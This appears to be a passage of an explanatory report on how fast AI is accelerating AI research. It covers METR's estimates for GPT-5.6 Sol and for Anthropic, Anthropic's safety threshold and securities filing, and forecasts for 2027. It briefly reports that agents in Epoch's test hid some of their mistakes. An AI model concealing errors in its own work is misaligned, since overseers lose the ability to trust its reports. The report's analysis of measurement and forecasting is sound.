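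Even a single component can be hard to measure. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended heavily on how it treated suspect runs. R&D World reports that discarding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of its figures robust, but it still concluded that Sol did not make fully automated AI research possible. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, so readers could not be sure that it was complete.

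### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders can test only the models that companies let them use, and much of the relevant evidence stays inside the companies. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to some of that evidence. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, examined figures on training, computing, staffing and AI use, and saw test scores for unreleased models, but did not ask to try those models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR received no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

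In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on it have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

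When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny describes two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. Only the first explanation would weaken the case for a doubling.

METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried many more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

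In informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. This figure need not contradict the estimate for the company as a whole. If employees were 12 times as fast at 55 per cent of the work that goes into a better model and no faster at the rest, the company would be about twice as fast.

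Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That reason is believable, but the company being assessed still decided which evidence the public could see. METR could say where Anthropic had removed something important, but acknowledged that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

There are some reasons to trust that judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming its own forecast. METR has also criticised Anthropic before, finding in the original version of a May review (METR, 2026) that the company had not adequately supported its claim that automated research by its models posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR has a reason to stay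 on good terms with companies that can refuse it access, but this would more likely have made it too gentle with Anthropic than too alarming.

### How Anthropic described its own progress

METR's access also allowed a rare comparison of a company's public and private statements. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, the company's central estimate was a speedup factor just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

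The public statement was accurate if Anthropic's central estimate was right, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader could just as easily have assumed a factor of 1.3 and drawn different conclusions about the following year.

The factor of 2 mattered because Anthropic had built a safety threshold around it. According to the policy as Chan and colleagues quoted it in March, the company would reach the threshold when it could compress "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the acceleration threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

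On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows either kind of evidence. Anthropic could therefore accept the consequences of crossing the threshold without saying that its existing models had doubled the pace of research.

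Anthropic's statement deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because a false statement in a securities filing can bring legal penalties. Anthropic still had mixed incentives. Investors may like to hear that progress is accelerating, and a company that warns them about a risk is harder to sue if the risk materialises. The expectation may be more useful to a forecaster than an observation would have been, because Anthropic knows more than any outsider about the models it plans to build.

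METR and Anthropic also used different baselines. METR compared the recent pace of AI improvement with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's threshold refers to the pace from 2018 to 2024. Doubling the later pace would be more than the threshold requires if AI was already improving faster in that period, but might not be enough if it was improving more slowly.

### How the whole can arrive suddenly

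These findings fit together if research depends on steps that agents do not yet do well. Suppose, with invented figures, that a project takes 100 days: 50 to write code, 30 to wait for experiments to run, and 20 to decide what to try and judge the results. An agent that wrote the code instantly would cut the project to 50 days, and further improvements in coding would not shorten it. If agents also made the decisions and judgements instantly, the project would take 30 days, and only faster experiments, for example through more computing power, could reduce that.

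Reliability has a similar effect. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete a 20-step project without error 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it will succeed 82 per cent of the time. A test of single steps would show a gain of only four percentage points, even though the agent had gone from usually failing at the project to usually succeeding. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. An agent that notices its own mistakes would do better, but the agents in Epoch's test hid some of theirs.

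Chan and colleagues make the same point about their own measures. A laboratory could automate nearly everything and still depend on people for one activity, such as setting research direction. The measures would show a high level of automation, but AI might not be progressing much faster. Automating that last activity could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the measures.

This makes it hard to choose a warning level in advance. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should reconsider any plans based on slow progress if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, or if it can complete software projects that take several weeks. These triggers are concrete, but a laboratory could automate more than half of its research and speed up only modestly, as in the coding example. The more important change might come much later.

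### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All the authors judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the author who expected it soonest had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50 per cent. The authors also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory.

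Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extended Anthropic's internal figures on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Some earlier forecasts were too cautious, including one by Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

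But these forecasts are less independent than they look. Todd's projection and METR's assessment both rely on Anthropic's data, and any forecast based on METR's estimate inherits its errors. Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from METR's published report, so outsiders cannot check the finding that would matter most for 2027. If Anthropic's rapid progress has causes that other laboratories do not share, the forecasts could all be wrong.

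A sceptic can accept that Anthropic has doubled its pace and still doubt the forecast. METR measured improvement on well-specified tasks, whereas agents in studies by Epoch and by Kirgis and colleagues failed at projects that required finding a good idea or recognising a sound result. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* represents this view. If skill at specified tasks does not carry over to open-ended ones, laboratories could get faster at engineering for years while people continued to choose the direction of research.

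Older expert forecasts also point to a later date, though they are now weak evidence. Sarma and colleagues cite a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median estimate for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. The survey predates most of the agents discussed here, and the median had already moved 13 years closer since the previous year's survey.

The failed tests are also going out of date quickly. By the time Epoch published, newer models had replaced the ones it gave its main test to, and companies have stronger unreleased models. Owen and Bye write that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models did far better than those of a year earlier would have done. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the skills relevant to AI research were improving quickly in public models and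 becoming harder to measure.

Epoch plans to repeat and expand InnovationEval, which could help decide between the two readings. If the AI Futures Project is right, an agent should soon match a human method it has never seen, and report honestly how it did so. If agents keep failing at this while their scores on specified tasks continue to rise, the sceptics' explanation will become more convincing.
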